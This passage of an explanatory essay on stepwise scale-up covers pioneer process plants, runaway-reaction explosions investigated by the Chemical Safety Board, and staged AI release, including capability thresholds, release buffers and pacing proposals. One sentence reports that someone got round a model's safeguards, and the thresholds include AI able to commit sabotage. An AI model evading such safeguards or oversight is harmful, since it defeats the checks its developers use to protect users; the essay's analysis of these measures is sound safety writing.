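The physicists' original design had 1,500 fuel channels in a roughly circular pattern. DuPont's engineers had added 504 more in the corners in case the calculations were wrong, although some of the physicists thought this a waste of time and money. Filling the extra channels made the active part of the reactor larger, so a smaller share of its neutrons escaped, which made up for those absorbed by xenon. B Reactor reached full power in February 1945. Adding channels to a finished, radioactive reactor would have been extremely difficult. Nobody had identified xenon poisoning beforehand, and the pilot plant had been too weak to reveal it, but the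 engineers had left enough margin to overcome it.

### RAND's study of pioneer plants

BASF and Hanford are famous partly because they succeeded. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981) is a better guide to how new plants usually turn out. The US Department of Energy funded the study by RAND, an American research organisation, because the estimated costs of synthetic fuel plants kept rising. Thirty-four companies supplied confidential data on 44 plants in the United States and Canada, with about 400 items on each. Most of the plants used some technology not previously used commercially.

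The cost analysis compared 106 estimates for 40 of the plants with their final costs. The researchers adjusted for inflation, strikes, bad weather, new regulations and changes in what the plant was to make, but estimates from the research stage still averaged only 49% of the final cost. By the end of engineering design, the average was 93%. Unproven technology was one of the best predictors of a low estimate. For every 10% of the investment that went into steps not yet used commercially, the estimate fell short by about another 3% of the final cost.

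To measure performance, they took each plant's output from the seventh to the twelfth month after start-up, as a percentage of what its designers had intended. Companies usually assumed at least 85%. The average was 72%, and 22 of 43 plants missed 85%. The equation that best fitted the results was

output (%) = 85.8 − 9.7*N* + 0.33*B* − 4.1*W* − 17.9*S*

*N* is the number of commercially new steps. Engineers size equipment using heat and mass balances, which are calculations of how much energy and material enters and leaves each step. *B* is the percentage of those balances that came from existing plants instead of theory. *W* is the difficulty of handling waste during development, on a scale from 0 to 5. *S* is 1 for a plant that mainly processes solids and 0 for any other.

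For a liquids plant with one new step, 70% of its balances known and a waste score of 2, the equation predicts 91% of the intended output. For a solids plant with three new steps, 25% of its balances known and the same waste score, it predicts 39%. In practice, plants that processed liquids and gases averaged 84%, and those that processed solids averaged 49%. Only two of the 15 solids plants reached 85%.

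The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in output, but that figure probably overstates its accuracy. The researchers used the same 43 plants to choose four predictors from a long list and to test them. Engineers also scored the waste problems after they knew how the plant had turned out. The companies picked which plants to submit, although RAND asked them not to choose any just because it had gone badly. The direction of the effects is therefore more reliable than the exact numbers.

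Merrow and colleagues also found no link between pilot plants and results, either for cost estimates or for output. Much of the pilot-plant data was missing, and companies may build pilot plants mainly for their hardest processes, which would hide any benefit. But the finding fits the rest of the analysis, which counted a step as new until somebody had used it commercially, even if it had worked in a pilot plant. The researchers concluded that a demonstration plant should use commercial-size equipment if it is to reduce the risk much.

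In a later RAND report, *A Quantitative Assessment of R&D Requirements for Solids Processing Technology*, Merrow (1986) found that solids were troublesome mainly for physical and mechanical reasons, not chemical ones, and that newer plants did no better than older ones. According to *The importance of storage, transfer, and collection*, two of the most common problems were moving the solids and handling very fine particles.

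Pilot plants are poor at revealing such problems. *How to avoid building a full-scale pilot plant* (Johanson, 1990) explains that many solids processes look feasible in pilot studies but become disasters at full scale, partly because the particles press together harder. A powder that pours freely from a small hopper may pack solid under its own weight at the bottom of a tall one and stop flowing.

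Merrow now runs Independent Project Analysis (IPA), a consultancy whose database includes nearly 1,300 projects with some new technology. The same pattern appears in this much larger sample. Each new step is associated with a loss in early output of about 2.6% for liquids and gases and nearly 8% for uniform solids. Plants with three new steps that process mixed solids, such as ore or household waste, produce less than half of what their owners planned.

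In 1981 the researchers saw no separate effect from connecting proven steps in a new way. With the larger sample, Merrow now finds that each new connection reduces output by 4.7% of the planned amount, and that project teams often don't consider these connections new technology. Companies never build a pilot plant just to test such connections, so they first try them at full scale.

### The case for skipping the pilot plant

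A pilot plant is expensive and slow. In IPA's data on chemical projects, the median pilot plant cost $15 million, and getting from early planning to start-up took an average of 29 months, during which a competitor may reach the market. Pilot plants also delivered the essential data only 70% of the time. Process development units cost about half as much but took almost as long, and they succeeded 40% of the time.

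A company can compare the price with what it expects to save:

expected saving = chance of a serious flaw × chance of finding it × cost avoided

Suppose a hidden flaw would cost $150 million to fix in the finished plant, and that IPA's success rates are the chances of finding it. A $15 million pilot plant then pays for itself if the chance of such a flaw is above 14%, and an $8 million development unit does if the chance is above 13%. Above about 16%, the pilot plant is the better investment. If the chance is only 5%, neither is worth building. These thresholds would all be higher if the calculation included the cost of delay.

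Calculation can sometimes rule out a process at less cost than a pilot plant. Gertenbach and Cooper describe researchers who planned to make diesel from pond algae and to collect the algae with centrifuges, as they did in the laboratory. A medium-sized plant would have to process 320,000 gallons of pond water a minute. At the published cost of $1,000 to $1,500 per ton of dry algae, the centrifuges alone would add at least $25 to each gallon of fuel.

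Computer simulation is most useful for liquids and gases whose composition is fully known. Merrow describes a process that engineers successfully scaled up from the laboratory bench to a commercial plant 350,000 times larger. Only two of its steps were new, and neither handled solids. For solids, Johanson recommends measuring how the material flows under the pressures and temperatures of the full-sized plant, which engineers can do without building the plant.

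Merrow's recent examples went badly. In one, a company's process for turning used plastic back into new plastic worked very well in the laboratory on simulated waste, and the company went straight to building the commercial plant. Partway through, it discovered that real waste contains things like cigarette ends and chewing gum, and that its chemistry could not cope with one of the contaminants. It had to stop and build a pilot plant.

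Another company wanted to make aviation fuel from a range of biological materials and skipped the pilot plant to save time. Its laboratory reactor had fouled, so engineers added a second reactor to the design. They also added more catalyst in case some raw materials contained substances that would disable it, although nobody could list those substances and the laboratory had never tested real raw materials. Far into the detailed design, the engineers found that they could not make the heat and mass balances add up, and they paused the project indefinitely. DuPont's spare channels at Hanford had worked because any neutron poison would need the same remedy. The fuel company's engineers were guessing at several problems, each of which might need its own solution.

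Some companies plan to build first and repair later. IPA's *The Lost Art of Technology Innovation in the Process Industry* reports that every such attempt in its database went badly. The luckier owners spent extraordinary amounts of time and money on repairs, while others abandoned their plants or had industrial accidents.

Some evidence supports pilot testing, though it is weaker than advocates suggest. Gertenbach and Cooper cite a 1998 study by McNulty of 41 mining and chemical projects. The 23 most successful typically had thorough pilot tests of their riskiest steps. If the seven worst had pilot plants at all, they used them to make product samples instead of checking the process, and three of the seven closed within three years. But the successful projects also used mature technology and familiar equipment, so they might have done well with less testing.

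These cases suggest that a company can reasonably skip the pilot plant when its process has few new steps and handles only liquids and gases, and when it has tested the real raw materials. The size of the jump in scale is a poor guide by itself. T2 Laboratories went straight from a one-litre reactor to full-scale production, a far smaller jump than the 350,000-fold one that succeeded.

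## Chemical accidents after uneventful small-scale work

A chemical process can run without trouble in the laboratory, and even for years in a factory, even though a temperature a few degrees higher would set off a far more violent reaction. T2 Laboratories, a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, made about 110 one-litre batches of a fuel additive without seeing anything alarming. It then built a production reactor, which exploded during its 175th batch in December 2007, killing four people and injuring 32. *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) reconstructs the accident. It was published by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot enforce rules.

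### T2 Laboratories: from one litre to 2,450 gallons

A chemist and a chemical engineer founded T2 in 1996 to blend solvents for printers. Two years later, a distributor asked them to make MCMT, a manganese compound that raises the octane rating of petrol. Neither had worked with reactive processes, and they waited two years before agreeing. The chemist then worked out a three-step process from old patents and tested it in a one-litre glass reactor in 2000 and 2001.

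The company went straight from there to a full-scale plant. Money was short, so the owners bought a used reactor, built in 1962, that held 2,450 gallons, or about 9,300 litres. By the cube-root rule, a vessel that size has about a twenty-first as much wall per litre to lose heat through as the one-litre reactor. The laboratory reactor had needed occasional heating but no cooling.

In the first step, molten sodium reacted with an organic liquid in a solvent called diglyme, giving off heat and hydrogen. The first production batch, in January 2004, produced unexpected heat in this step. The owners added cooling to the step, adjusted the recipe and started another batch. The reaction ran out of control in batch 5, and batch 10 also got hotter than they expected. They changed the recipe in each of the first ten batches and never repeated a recipe to isolate the problem.

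After batch 11, the engineer wrote to investors that the plant had started up successfully. At batch 42, in July 2005, T2 increased its batch size by a third. The Board found no record that anyone had analyzed the effect on cooling or pressure relief. By the end of 2007, demand had grown and the plant was making three batches a week.

On 19 December, the operator running batch 175 noticed a cooling problem and, at 1:23 pm, had a colleague phone the owners. The engineer came back, looked at the reactor, told an employee he thought there would be a fire, and motioned people away. He returned to the control room, 50 feet from the reactor. The reactor burst at 1:33 with the force of about 1,400 pounds of TNT. The explosion killed the engineer, the operator and two other employees, and threw debris up to a mile. Most of the injured were working at neighbouring businesses.

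The Board concluded that loss of cooling was the only credible cause, but it couldn't determine which part had failed. The cooling water had no emergency backup, so a single stuck valve or blocked pipe could have stopped the cooling. T2 did no preventive maintenance on the system and ran its parts until they broke. A drain valve had already failed at least once.

### The reaction above 390 °F

The batch overheated because it lost cooling. The force of the explosion came from a second reaction, which the owners probably didn't know about. The table lists the normal procedure for the first step alongside the temperatures that mattered later.

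| Temperature | What happened there |
|---|---|
| 210 °F (99 °C) | With the sodium melted, the operator started the mixer |
| 300 °F (149 °C) | The operator turned off the heating, and the reaction kept warming the mixture |
| About 350 °F (177 °C) | The intended reaction gave off most of its heat |
| 360 °F (182 °C) | The operator started the cooling |
| 380 °F (193 °C) | The chemist's laboratory batches never got hotter than this |
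| 390 °F (199 °C) | Above this, sodium reacted violently with the diglyme |

All 110 laboratory batches stayed at least 10 °F below the threshold for the second reaction, so another thousand at the same temperatures would not have triggered it either. The procedure also left little room for error, because the mixture was already heating itself and the operator began cooling it when it was only 30 °F below that threshold.

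A laboratory tested T2's recipe for the Board in two commercially available calorimeters. The first tests used small open cells. Some of the liquid evaporated and the tests didn't show the full violence of the runaway, but they still showed the second reaction. The laboratory then used a larger, 116-millilitre cell.

The pressure peaked below 100 pounds per square inch (psi) with this cell open. In two tests with the cell sealed, the same recipe reached 1,512 and 1,788 psi and burst it. At its fastest, the second reaction heated the mixture by 2,340 °F a minute and raised the pressure by 32,000 psi a minute. A mixture of just sodium, diglyme and a little of the mineral oil that sodium comes packed in also burst a sealed cell, which suggested that the danger came from the solvent.

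T2's reactor had a 4-inch rupture disk, a metal plate that bursts at a set pressure to let gas out. Employees said it was set at 400 psi. At 32,000 psi a minute, pressure would rise from 400 psi to the reactor's rated limit of 600 psi in less than half a second. The Board judged that a relief device of any size set at 400 psi was unlikely to save the reactor once the second reaction had begun.

The same disk set at 75 psi would probably have prevented the explosion. It would have burst during the first reaction, while the mixture was still heating comparatively slowly. The liquids would then have boiled off through the vent, taking heat and unreacted ingredients with them, and the mixture would probably never have reached 390 °F. But the engineer had sized the disk for the hydrogen that a normal batch gives off, and the Board found no evidence that T2 had considered a runaway reaction.

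### What T2's record could show

By December 2007, T2 had made 133 batches at the larger size without an explosion. If we treat those batches as alike and independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 2.3% on the risk of an explosion per batch. At three batches a week, that upper bound means an average of one explosion every 15 weeks. The true risk could have been much lower, but 133 batches were too few to rule out a rate that no owner would accept. The laboratory record was even less useful because it covered only one-litre batches that stayed below 380 °F.

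The second reaction began about 40 °F above the normal reaction temperature. The Board measured that margin after the accident, using less than 50 grams of mixture at a time. T2 could have run the same tests before building the plant. It would have learned that a cooling failure could destroy the reactor, and it would have had a reason to install a second water supply and a rupture disk set to burst at a lower pressure.

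T2 also had readings from its first ten batches, and three of those batches produced more heat than the owners had predicted, so the owners misunderstood the reaction in some way. But these batches ended without an explosion, like the G650 flights on which a wing dropped and came back up, and T2 adjusted the process and carried on. The fire destroyed the records of later batches, so nobody can tell how close any of them came to 390 °F.

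One of T2's design consultants had told the company to do a hazard and operability study, in which a team goes through a process and considers what would happen if each temperature, flow or pressure went wrong. The Board found no evidence that T2 ever did one. A thorough study would have had to cover a loss of cooling, and nobody could have predicted the effects of that from the one-litre batches.

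### Morton's pilot batches and the chart that stopped at 150 °C

Unlike T2, Morton International did not skip the intermediate stage, but its reactor still exploded. On 8 April 1998, a 2,000-gallon vessel overheated at Morton's plant in Paterson, New Jersey, during production of Yellow 96, a fuel dye. The explosion and fire injured nine workers, two of them seriously. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chemical Manufacturing Incident* traces the accident to research from a decade earlier.

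Morton's researchers in England knew that the dye gave off considerable heat when it decomposed at high temperature. The Board's later tests detected decomposition from 195 °C. The researchers controlled the intended reaction by adding one ingredient in four portions and letting the heat subside each time. They also recommended calorimetry to find out how fast the mixture would react in the worst case and how large an emergency vent it needed. They faxed their advice to Paterson in April 1989, but Morton never ran the calorimetry tests.

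Paterson's staff instead decided to load both ingredients at the start and then heat the mixture in stages. This reduced workers' exposure to a toxic ingredient but made all the heat of the reaction available at once. Another Morton plant, in Illinois, made six pilot batches of 80 to 425 gallons and kept them all under control.

In 1995, a hazard review team at Paterson reached the question "What if runaway reaction occurs?" and wrote "Not Applicable". The team was relying on the pilot batches and on production batches that appeared to have gone well. Its members later said they hadn't known about the English research.

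Several of those production batches had overheated. The process was supposed to finish at 150 to 153 °C, but the chart recorder's scale ended at 150 °C. On some batches the pen went off the chart for half an hour or more. A digital display still showed the temperature but did not record it. Supervisors saw high temperatures as a threat to the dye's quality, and the written instructions gave the same reason for staying below 160 °C.

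In 1996, the Paterson plant moved the process from 1,000-gallon to 2,000-gallon vessels to avoid contaminating one dye with another, and made the batches about 9% larger. Together, the changes reduced the cooling surface per gallon of mixture by about 10%. Nobody put them through the plant's procedure for reviewing changes.

| | Batches | Batches that overheated |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 25 | 5 |
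| After the change | 6 | 3 |

The rate rose from 20% to 50%, but six batches are too few to prove much. If the change had made no difference, at least three of the eight hot batches would still have fallen among the last six about one time in six. A manager who looked only at these counts could reasonably have waited for more data.

The temperatures were much stronger evidence. Operators told the Board that batch 31 had reached 180 to 200 °C, close to or above the decomposition temperature. On the sheet for batch 28, an operator had written "cooling water of no use". The batch after number 31 exploded. The operators had started it too warm, left the steam on too long and turned on the cooling late, but no one had told them that a runaway was possible.

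### Synthron's slightly larger order

Synthron made additives for paints and powder coatings in Morganton, North Carolina. In January 2006, a customer ordered 12% more of one additive than a standard batch produced. To avoid running two half-size batches, the plant superintendent enlarged the recipe. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Runaway Chemical Reaction and Vapor Cloud Explosion* (2007) shows how this small change more than doubled the rate at which the reaction released heat.

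The additive was a polymer, made by linking small molecules called monomers. Operators normally put some of the monomer into the reactor at the start and fed in the rest slowly during a second stage. The superintendent put nearly all of the extra monomer into the first charge. Since that charge normally held only about a quarter of the total, a 12% increase in total monomer meant a 45% increase at the start. The plant was also short of one solvent, so the batch contained less solvent than usual, and a larger share of it had a higher boiling point. The mixture boiled nearly 5 °C hotter than the standard one, while the plant's chemist had expected a rise of about 1 °C.

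If the reaction rate is proportional to the amount of monomer, 45% more monomer produces 1.45 times as much heat. If the rate also doubles with every 10 °C, another 5 °C multiplies the heat by about 1.4. By this rough estimate, the two together produce heat at about twice the normal rate. From its calorimetry, the Board put the figure at 2.3 times or more.

The reactor relied on boiling solvent for cooling. Scale and rust had built up in its condenser over 30 years and had probably cut its capacity by at least a quarter. The reaction produced vapour faster than the condenser could condense it, and the pressure rose. Solvent vapour leaked around a hatch that workers had closed with only 4 of its 18 clamps, and the vapour ignited. The explosion killed one worker and injured 14 people.

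An earlier manager at Synthron had used a simple form of stepwise testing. He started each new product with a batch size based on past experience and gradually increased it, watching the liquid through a window in the pipe below the condenser. He stopped increasing it when the liquid showed that the condenser was close to flooding. This was a real warning sign, and the method apparently worked for those recipes. But it left batch sizes close to the condenser's limit, and nobody documented how much cooling the condenser could provide.

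Synthron's president replaced the management team in 2005. The new managers had no experience with polymers and didn't know how much margin the standard batches had. On the day of the explosion, the senior operator looked through the same window and thought the flow was normal. Several minutes later, he heard a loud hiss and saw vapour escaping. The altered recipe's heat output rose too quickly for a glance through the window to be enough of a check.

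### Givaudan: the same recipe in another reactor

On 12 November 2024, a reactor burst at a factory in Louisville, Kentucky, where D.D. Williamson, a subsidiary of the Swiss company Givaudan, made caramel colouring for food. The explosion killed two workers and seriously injured three others. In its final report, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found nothing abnormal about the ingredients or their quantities that could have caused the accident (*Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson*, 2026). The factory had been making the product, number 484, since at least 2012.

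The scale hadn't changed much either. Reactor 6, which burst, held 2,500 gallons and was similar in size to the older Reactor 2. But the equipment was different. D.D. Williamson had moved Reactor 6 from a closed factory in California and installed it in 2021, shortly before Givaudan bought the company. Its emergency relief system was based on Reactor 2's, although the factory had no document explaining how that design was chosen.

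The company already had evidence that such a system might be too small. In 2012, it had tested the ingredients of another product, number 034, in a sealed calorimeter, where they heated up sharply and produced gas. The company fitted larger relief valves to Reactors 3 and 4, which made that product, but didn't test any other products. It kept few records of why it had made the change, and the team that designed Reactor 6 didn't know about the tests.

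Reactor 6's relief valve had an opening of 4.2 square inches. According to the Board's modelling, it needed at least 16.7. Enlarging it to 10.3, the size used on Reactors 3 and 4, would have helped but still been too little. To size the valve correctly, the company needed to test product 484 itself.

On the day of the accident, the valve in the reactor's ordinary vent pipe stuck shut, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine. Steam normally left through this pipe and carried heat away. With the vent closed, the temperature and pressure climbed, and the sugar decomposed faster and faster. The relief system opened at about 75 psi as intended but couldn't keep up. The reactor burst about 18 minutes after the vent closed, at a pressure of at least 237 psi.

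In the Board's tests, the main runaway began at 243 °F (117 °C), but the Givaudan factory ran this stage at 300 °F (149 °C). Its normal batches were therefore already hot enough to run away, and the open vent helped keep them under control, whereas at T2 a batch had to exceed its normal temperature before the dangerous reaction began. The factory had made product 484 in Reactor 6 at least four times in the previous month, but more batches with a working vent would not have shown what would happen without one.

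The operators still had a chance to escape. The factory's procedures required them to evacuate if they couldn't control the reaction and the pressure approached 75 psi. The pressure reached 75 psi about three and a half minutes before the explosion. No alarm sounded, and key staff didn't know the limit or what to do when a reactor reached it. They stayed in the control room, 40 feet from the reactor, trying to work out what was wrong.

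### The 2002 survey and its missing denominator

The Morton explosion led the U.S. Chemical Safety Board to look for similar accidents across the United States, according to the Board's *Two-Year Staff Investigation Points to Gaps in OSHA and Industry Standards*. It published the results in *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002). According to the Board's later summary in the T2 report, 167 serious incidents involving uncontrolled reactions killed 108 people between January 1980 and June 2001. Runaway reactions caused 35% of the incidents, or about 58. All the deaths came from 48 of the incidents, according to ISHN's *Reactives need tighter regulation, says U.S. chemical safety board* (2002).

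Like the sample of flight-test accidents, the survey can't give a failure rate, because it doesn't count the processes that companies scaled up safely. If American companies scaled up 1,000 reactions a year over those 21 and a half years, the failure rate would be about 1 in 370, even if all 58 runaways had followed a scale-up. With 50,000 scale-ups a year, it would be about 1 in 18,500.

The count of failures is also uncertain. Many of the incidents had nothing to do with scaling up, and only a quarter of them began in reactors. Other incidents may be missing from the count. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary* (2021) notes that data collected by OSHA and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could not be used to track such incidents or analyze trends.

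The same gap makes it hard to measure how much calorimetry helps. If 80% of the companies that had runaways hadn't tested their reactions, the significance of that figure would depend on how many companies without runaways hadn't tested theirs. If that figure were also 80%, there would be no sign that testing helps. If it were only 20%, untested processes would be running away about 16 times as often as tested ones. Accident reports supply only the first percentage, so the argument for calorimetry rests on the physics and on individual cases in which a test reveals the danger.

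OSHA's *CSB Study & Report* (2004) found that in more than 90% of the incidents surveyed, the information needed to prevent the accident was already documented and public. Before its 2004 runaway in Georgia, for example, MFG Chemical missed published accounts of two earlier runaways with the same product, according to EHS Today's *CSB Report*. But it is much easier to find the relevant paper after an explosion, when investigators know which reaction to look up.

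Information about the hazard would have been harder for T2 to find. The Board found nothing published specifically about the reactive hazards of making MCMT, but a 1960 patent on its list of patents related to the process suggests that sodium and diglyme react slightly above the temperature T2 used. A chemist reading the patent for a recipe could easily have missed this.

### Failure of the method, or failure to use it?

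To judge stepwise testing fairly after an explosion, we should ask whether the usual tests, chosen with the knowledge available at the time, would have found the danger. If we always concluded that somebody must have skipped a step, no accident could count against stepwise testing.

Measurements would very probably have revealed the danger in all four cases. The Board found T2's second reaction by running the company's normal recipe in a standard instrument. Morton's researchers had asked for the tests that Morton didn't run. Synthron's parent company could have used its calorimeters in Europe to compare the standard recipe with the altered one. D.D. Williamson had found a dangerous reaction in one product and needed only to repeat the test on the others. These accidents therefore mainly show what happens when companies leave out the measurements.

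These four accidents are much weaker evidence about how often the full method fails. They can't show that it rarely fails, because none of the companies both tested its reaction properly and acted on the results. To judge that, we would need cases in which a company did both and still had a runaway.

Making larger and larger batches as long as nothing goes wrong is a cruder method, and it did fail. Concept Sciences, a Pennsylvania company, developed a hydroxylamine process in the laboratory and then built a 10-gallon pilot plant. Its first full-size batch exploded in February 1999, killing four employees and a manager from a neighbouring business. The Board found that the company had never systematically evaluated the reaction's hazards at any stage of development, even though safety data sheets warned that concentrated hydroxylamine could explode. An intermediate stage helps only if engineers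 use it to measure something relevant to the danger. At Morton, where every pilot batch was uneventful, that stage did harm, because the review team took the successful batches as a reason not to consider a runaway reaction at all.

The accidents reflect a weakness in stepwise testing as well as mistakes by the companies. The method depends on people knowing which measurement they need, and T2's staff didn't know that runaway tests were necessary. In a 2006 survey of chemical engineering departments at 180 US universities, only 11% required undergraduates to study process safety.

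The main US federal rules on process safety apply to listed chemicals and to certain quantities of flammable material. They didn't cover T2's first reaction step or Givaudan's caramel. In 2002, the Board asked OSHA and the EPA to extend the rules to reactive hazards. Neither had done so by May 2026, when the Board counted 15 further incidents involving reactive chemicals that the rules didn't cover, with 31 deaths in total. Companies outside the rules can still choose to follow the published guidance, but Carolyn Merritt, a former head of the Board, told Congress that not all of them do.

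## How AI models are tested and released in stages

An AI company can go a step further by training a more capable model or by letting more people use one it already has. In 2019, OpenAI released in steps a language model called GPT-2, a program that learns to predict the next word of a text. OpenAI had the full model by February but published only a small version, with fewer parameters (the values that training adjusts), because it worried that people would use the full one to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions over the next nine months. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from three of the versions.

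| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The ratings work a little like readings at test points. Doubling the model's size in August raised its credibility rating by 0.65, and doubling it again in November added only 0.19. OpenAI also reported no strong evidence of misuse, but that did not measure the margin of safety. OpenAI did not fully control the pace of release, because two computer science graduates had trained and published their own copy of the full-size model in August.

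### Iterative deployment

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company was cautious with GPT-2 because it then expected artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work, to arrive in a sudden jump. In that case, developers could learn little about the dangerous model from weaker ones, and could only practice for it by handling the weaker ones with exaggerated care. OpenAI now expects a series of systems that become steadily more useful, so it tries to make the next one safe by learning from the current one, an approach it calls iterative deployment.

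OpenAI assesses each model before and after release and uses what it learns from real users to plan the next safeguards. It acknowledges that this approach depends on gradual change, the first of the five conditions for stepwise testing. It also cautions that lessons from earlier models, or from different training methods, are useful but not definitive for later ones.

Iterative deployment makes ordinary use part of the test, whereas airlines don't carry passengers until the test crew has finished. OpenAI considers testing through ordinary use an advantage because it gives society time to adapt. For a model too risky to release widely, the company suggests testing it in closed settings, limiting access to trusted users, or releasing things the model has developed instead of the model itself.

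### Thresholds and buffers

Many companies name dangerous abilities in advance, as capability thresholds, and test for them during development so that they don't first learn from ordinary use that a model can, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes these as abilities that would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards.

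Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the first version of its scaling policy in September 2023. It measured steps in effective compute, which is the amount of calculation used in training, adjusted for better methods. If a new method gets the same result from half the calculation, a model trained with it counts as having used twice as much as it actually did. The policy required Anthropic to test again after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements made after training.

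The first version also had a sixfold buffer. Suppose a dangerous ability would appear at effective compute *D*. The tests had to be sensitive enough to give a warning at *D*/6. A model that passed would therefore be below *D*/6, and the next test would come at no more than

4 × *D*/6 ≈ 0.67*D*

The buffer was larger than the step, so a model should not have been able to pass the threshold between tests. This rule applies the third condition for stepwise testing, that each step be smaller than the remaining margin.

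How much time that leaves depends on the speed of progress. A footnote to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a year in which compute and efficiency both triple, which multiplies effective compute by nine. At that rate, a fourfold step takes about seven and a half months, and going from 0.67*D* to *D* takes about ten weeks. Under the fourfold rule alone, Anthropic would therefore have at least ten weeks or so to finish testing and strengthen its safeguards. If progress were twice as fast, the minimum would be less than five weeks. The three-month rule would usually trigger the test earlier.

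Anthropic dropped the sixfold requirement in October 2024. A test can give a warning at *D*/6 only if somebody knows how the ability grows with compute, and the company concluded that the science of testing was not mature enough to predict this confidently. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It thought this posed little risk while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

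The same review found that one round of tests had finished three days late and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic lengthened the three-month interval to six months because frequent deadlines had left its teams too little time to improve their methods. The revised rules let it keep its existing safeguards if it judged a model to be "sufficiently far away" from a threshold, but they set no fixed number for that distance.

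Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026, requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, rather than setting a fixed step in compute. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analyzed in public. For a model used only inside the company, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

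The policy's thresholds cover help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, AI systems with enough access and independence to commit serious sabotage, and automated research. Anthropic would consider the research threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. A doubling in the rate of AI progress would also count if it plausibly came from automation and seemed likely to lead to further acceleration. The company has revised this definition twice since February 2026 and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

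The measurements are also getting harder to interpret. In February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the then-current research threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. The August report included a stronger model that Anthropic had not released. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* says this model scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for the released Mythos 5.

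Crossing a threshold doesn't automatically stop development. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still commits to delaying as needed when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or when all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures that it has yet to match.

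### Release by groups of users

In April 2026, Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos model but kept it from the public because hackers could use it to break into computer networks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026). TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026) reports that about 150 organizations received a preview.

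In June Anthropic released a successor under two names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards that passed requests on some sensitive topics to a weaker model. It set the safeguards conservatively, knowing they would catch some harmless requests, and reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. It released Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted, to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure.

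Within weeks, somebody found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government responded by imposing export controls. The models returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, though it still barred work such as virology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

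The November versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are again one model. Organizations that want Mythos for cybersecurity or biomedical research apply through a verification programme, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic outlined such a system in 2024, when it planned to assess whether applicants were trustworthy and whether their intended use was beneficial.

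Each step of GPT-2's release brought a larger model, whereas with Fable and Mythos the model stays the same while the users and safeguards change. This lets Anthropic tighten or loosen a restriction without training a new model, but it doesn't address risks that arise inside the company before release.

### Waiting before the next step

Those internal risks are the main reason for recent proposals to slow development. AI now does part of the work of building its successors, so each new model could shorten the time to the next. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower gains in capability so that safety work could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined legislation to achieve this but rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable.

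As Parekh (2026) summarizes the plan in *AI*, companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they started training it, when they started using it internally, and when they released it. The government or licensed testers could block both training and release. Capability thresholds would hold back models whose safety had not improved along with their capabilities. Companies would also have to wait before using a significantly stronger model to improve the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days.

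The wait limits how often a model can help build its successor, which then helps build another. With 60 to 90 days between rounds, there could be at most four to six rounds a year, even if training took no time. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which would allow up to 26 rounds a year. During the wait, the company can still use the new model for safety and security work and older models for anything.

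Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations might be enough once AI begins to improve itself. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while six of the length Amodei wants in law would total 360 to 540 days. The Straits Times reports that Amodei has answered criticism of this kind by saying that even a short delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, and that Anthropic may lengthen the delay.

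Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It used the time partly to find and fix over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. It has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. These pauses resemble the scheduled breaks to "stop and consider" that Hashii and Thompson recommend between flights, except that much of Anthropic keeps working on capabilities during them.

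The same month, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. This figure may not be comparable to the company's research threshold, though it seems close. Under the July revision, a large speed-up from AI doesn't count toward the threshold if other factors are slowing progress by as much.

### What to measure a step in

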